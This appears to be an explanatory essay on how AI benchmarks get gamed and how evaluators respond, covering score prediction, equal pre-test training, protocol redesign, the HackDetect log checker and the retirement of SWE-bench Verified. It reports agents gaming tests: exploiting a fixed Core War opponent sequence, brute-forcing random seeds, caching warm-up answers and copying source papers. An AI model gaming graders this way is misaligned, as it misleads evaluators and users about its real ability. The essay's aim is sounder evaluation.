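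How well several measures protect against gaming depends on how the evaluator combines them. Suppose a leaderboard uses ten tests, and model B beats model A on seven of them and averages 2 points higher. If A's developer trains on the questions of one test and gains 25 points on it, A's average rises by 2.5 points and A takes the lead. If the leaderboard instead counted how many tests each model won, training on one test could change only one result, and the developer would have to train on three tests for A to win six to four.

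*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) uses methods from voting theory to study how many of a benchmark's datasets a developer would need to include in a model's training to reach the rank it wants. Ranking models by their number of wins makes it harder to take the lead with one very high score, but ignores whether a model won by one point or by thirty.

Ten tests are also less informative than they seem if they measure much the same thing. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes BenchPress, a program that predicts a model's missing benchmark scores from its known ones. BenchPress ranked two models correctly 92.1% of the time when their true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points, and 88.0% of the time when they differed by at least two.

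An evaluator could use this predictability to detect possible gaming. If a model scores far above its predicted score on one famous benchmark and nowhere else, its developer may have trained on that benchmark. A model that really specialises in mathematics would also stand out, so a surprising score justifies an audit but doesn't prove gaming. The check fails if a developer prepares for all the usual benchmarks at once.

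### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend the opposite approach: accept that developers prepare for tests, and give every model the same practice before testing it. Equal preparation shouldn't distort the ranking, just as the college coaching that added 3 points to every score wouldn't.

Zhang and colleagues trained a separate copy of each of 61 models for each of 24 benchmarks, 1,464 copies in all, and ranked the models before and after training. If models differ mainly in general ability, different benchmarks should rank them similarly. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

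The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76 after the extra training. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks on average ranked about 76% of pairs of models in the same order before the training and 88% after it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For the two mathematics tests, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84, so even tests of similar skills had disagreed mainly because some models had been trained more for one than for the other.

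Zhang and colleagues left out six benchmarks on which the extra training behaved oddly, for instance by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models, so the results describe benchmarks on which practice helps. They also cover only models of up to 14 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading ones. Agreement between benchmarks doesn't guarantee that any of them measures what a user needs. The new ranking would be useful to a company that wants to train a model for its own purposes, but the ordinary scores are a better guide for someone who wants to use a model as it comes.

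The choice of practice material can change a model's benchmark score. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained one model on 1,000 examples from each of several sources. Its accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 16% depending on the source.

Their alternative trains the model on the test's own questions. The evaluator first trains it on one solved example from the test so that it learns the format. The model then answers each remaining question many times, and training rewards its most frequent answer. It can't memorise the other correct answers because it is never given them. Wang and Heckel also trained models on half of a test and found that they did almost as well on the unseen half.

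They applied this method to a mathematics model and to versions of it that other researchers had trained to reason better. In the published results, those versions led the original by an average of 27 points. When all the models received the same preparation, the lead almost disappeared, although DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had been trained on a stronger model's answers, kept an advantage.

Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains came from familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. That may be right, but they prepared models with reinforcement learning on mathematics questions, much like the training that had produced some of the improved versions. The original model may have caught up because it learned the same skill, as with the extra practice for GSM8K.

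Equal preparation deals with only one advantage. It does nothing about an agent that alters its grader or recognises a safety test.

### Rules that are safe to publish

Some tests can be redesigned so that a perfectly informed agent still has to do the task. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this property protocol validity. A score is evidence of an ability only if the agent needs that ability to get the score. The protocol includes the questions, the scoring rule, and everything the agent can see, change or learn from during the test.

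One case comes from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. In the game Core War, programs called warriors share a simulated memory and try to disable each other. The task was to write one warrior to do well against a range of opponents. The grader ran 100 rounds in a row against each opponent, following a fixed sequence, and let the warrior keep a small private memory between rounds.

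Claude Opus 4.8 worked out this structure and wrote an entry to suit it. The entry alternated between two ready-made strategies in the early rounds, then used whichever had won more often for the rest of the match. Adapting to an opponent takes skill, but the task was meant to test a different skill.

Shao and colleagues recommend choosing new opponents and random seeds and erasing the memory between rounds. They didn't rerun the task with these changes, but an invented example shows why they should work. Suppose there are two kinds of opponent. Each ready-made strategy wins 80% of rounds against one kind and 20% against the other, while a well-designed warrior wins 65% against both. If the adaptive entry tries each strategy five times, it picks the right one about 98% of the time and then uses it for the remaining 90 rounds.

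| Entry | Same opponent for 100 rounds, memory kept | Random opponent each round, memory erased |
|---|---|---|
| Two strategies and a record of results | 76 wins | 50 wins |
| Well-designed warrior | 65 wins | 65 wins |

Under the new rule, earlier rounds give no information about the next opponent, and the entry can't retain anything from them. The evaluator can publish everything, including the grader's code and the odds of meeting each kind of opponent, except the next random draw, which has to stay secret until the round begins. An agent that reads what is published will find no better plan than to write a warrior that does well against every kind of opponent.

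In another test, Shao and colleagues' agents faced a series of choices with uncertain rewards, which a random number generator produced from a starting number called a seed. One agent tried about 200,000 seeds until it found the one that reproduced what it had seen, then chose correctly every time, raising its score from about 0.4 to a perfect 1.0. Evaluators therefore need seeds that an agent can't find by trying every possibility.

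Shao and colleagues report scores from before and after a related repair. In a test of whether agents can work out what causes what from a table of data, the program that generated the table always listed causes before their effects. An agent that assumed this order scored 0.639, compared with 0.018 without the shortcut. Shuffling the columns removes this advantage, and the evaluator can announce that the order is random.

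Randomness makes scores less precise. A fixed sequence gives the same result every time, but a warrior that wins 65% of rounds on average will often win 60 or 70 out of 100. The evaluator needs about 750 rounds for each warrior before the gap between a 65% win rate and a 60% one is twice its standard error. The opponents also have to represent the full range of opponents the evaluator cares about. If there are only two and both are public, an agent can write a warrior that beats those two and nothing else.

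### Reading the record afterwards

Designers won't foresee every shortcut, so evaluators also inspect what agents did. Shao and colleagues' program HackDetect searches the record of a finished run for three things: a shortcut that the test made available, evidence that the agent used it, and credit from the grader for the result. If an agent opens a hidden file but doesn't use it, its score isn't counted as misleading. An empty answer that receives full marks is counted, even though the agent did nothing to cause it, as happened on WildClawBench when an agent read a book chapter, stopped without writing the summary, and got a perfect score.

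They ran HackDetect on 2,385 records from 15 benchmarks. The most striking result came from Frontier Science, which gives agents research problems taken from published papers. Agents passed 494 of 960 attempts, but HackDetect flagged 331 of those passes as mostly the result of finding the source paper and copying from it. Counting only the remaining passes would cut the success rate from 51% to 17%. As with the hacking contests, agents might have solved some of these problems without looking them up, so 17% probably understates their ability.

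People checked 53 of these records by hand. HackDetect had caught 29 of the 38 cases of copying and missed 9. It had also wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 agents that had done the work themselves, but 12 cases are too few to give a reliable false positive rate. Its judge was usually GPT-5.5, which had also produced more than half of the Frontier Science passes.

HackDetect found problems in 24 of 36 tasks on AutoLab, a set of research and engineering tasks. This figure isn't comparable to the similar one above, because it includes shortcuts that nobody took. In one task the files contained the expected results, but the agent still wrote a genuine program. Such a flaw needs to be fixed before the task is used to test an agent that might exploit it, but it didn't inflate this agent's score.

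Inspection doesn't stop agents from learning how a benchmark works, and it is only possible if somebody has kept the full record. Even then, some shortcuts are hard to spot. One agent that had to write a fast program noticed that the grader used the same inputs for the warm-up and the timed run. Its program stored the answers during the warm-up and returned them in 0.009 milliseconds during the timed run. Storing results is normal programming practice, so an inspector who read the code without knowing how the grader worked would probably have approved it.

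### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

When inspection finds too many faults, an evaluator can retire the test. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 as a more reliable version of an existing programming benchmark (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). It had software engineers review 1,699 problems, with three engineers assigned to each, and kept 500. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

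OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two main reasons, one of which is that the grader rejected correct work. OpenAI took 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. Some tests required details that the task had never mentioned. In one case, a working repair failed unless it included a function called "get_annotation". Other tests checked for repairs to additional bugs that the description had left out.

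That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If no legitimate fix could pass any of them, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%, and the best model had already reached 80.9%. Progress had slowed to six points in six months, perhaps largely because scores were already close to that limit.

The other reason was contamination. The problems come from public software projects that many AI developers use as training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem to see what they remembered. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its ID number. GPT-5 could see the official fixes and could have given hints, so a second model checked the strongest cases and people reviewed the published examples.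 This is good evidence that each model had seen some of the problems, but it doesn't show how much that affected their scores.

The two faults made each other worse, because the test's proxy error gave an advantage to models that had already seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the grader required a setting called "edit_only", which the task never mentioned. GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that a later version of the software had introduced it. An equally good programmer who hadn't seen that version would have failed.

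OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in its place. According to Ganhotra, that recommendation lasted five months. OpenAI withdrew it in July 2026 after finding that about 30% of the tasks in the public part of SWE-bench Pro were broken. The top score on the public part had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Retiring a benchmark removes a misleading score, but the replacement can have the same faults.

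Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* still describes the benchmark but labels it "Flawed". This seems better than deleting old scores, because readers can see both the score and the reason to distrust it.

### Secrecy or outside checking

OpenAI concluded that evaluators should write more questions in private. It points to its own benchmark GDPval, for which professionals write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the answers. This is slow and expensive, but the argument for it is strong. Evaluators can publish secret questions later, but they can't undo publication. SWE-bench Verified was built from public material, so developers could contaminate their models accidentally by training on ordinary code. Secrecy also protects honest developers, who would otherwise lose to less careful ones. A theoretical objection to secret rules is that people who guess them wrongly can suffer for it.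 This objection has less force here, because developers can know the rule and the kind of task without having the questions.

Ganhotra argues for outside checking with the slogan "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Ganhotra wants evaluators to publish how they reviewed a benchmark and what they removed, any requirements that its tests leave unstated, what they did to prevent leaks, and a separate score for the cleanest part of the test. Companies' internal benchmarks should meet the same standard, in Ganhotra's view. In April 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 had scored 73.1% on a private programming test, up from 68.5% for its predecessor. OpenAI did not disclose what the test contained, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it has the faults OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified.

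Because the benchmark is open, anyone can look up the task that required "get_annotation" and confirm that OpenAI was right. Openness didn't prevent its faults, though, and the benchmark stayed in use for 18 months after outsiders criticised it. FrontierMath's errors were at least as common, and the public had to rely on Epoch AI to find them.

Secrecy is hardest to defend when the company being tested has the questions and nobody else does, as with most of FrontierMath. Outsiders can't check the test, while the company with the strongest interest in the score can study it. An evaluator who wants the benefits of secrecy should therefore keep the questions from every developer, including the one that pays for them.

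Once a question has been retired from the test, keeping it secret protects nobody, so the evaluator can publish it with the answers, the models' transcripts and any audit results. OpenAI could have done more of this with SWE-bench Pro. Ganhotra complains that it published its overall finding but not its verdict on each task. Outsiders would still find errors late, after the scores had been used in advertisements and purchasing decisions, but an evaluator has a good reason to check every question beforehand if outsiders will eventually do so.
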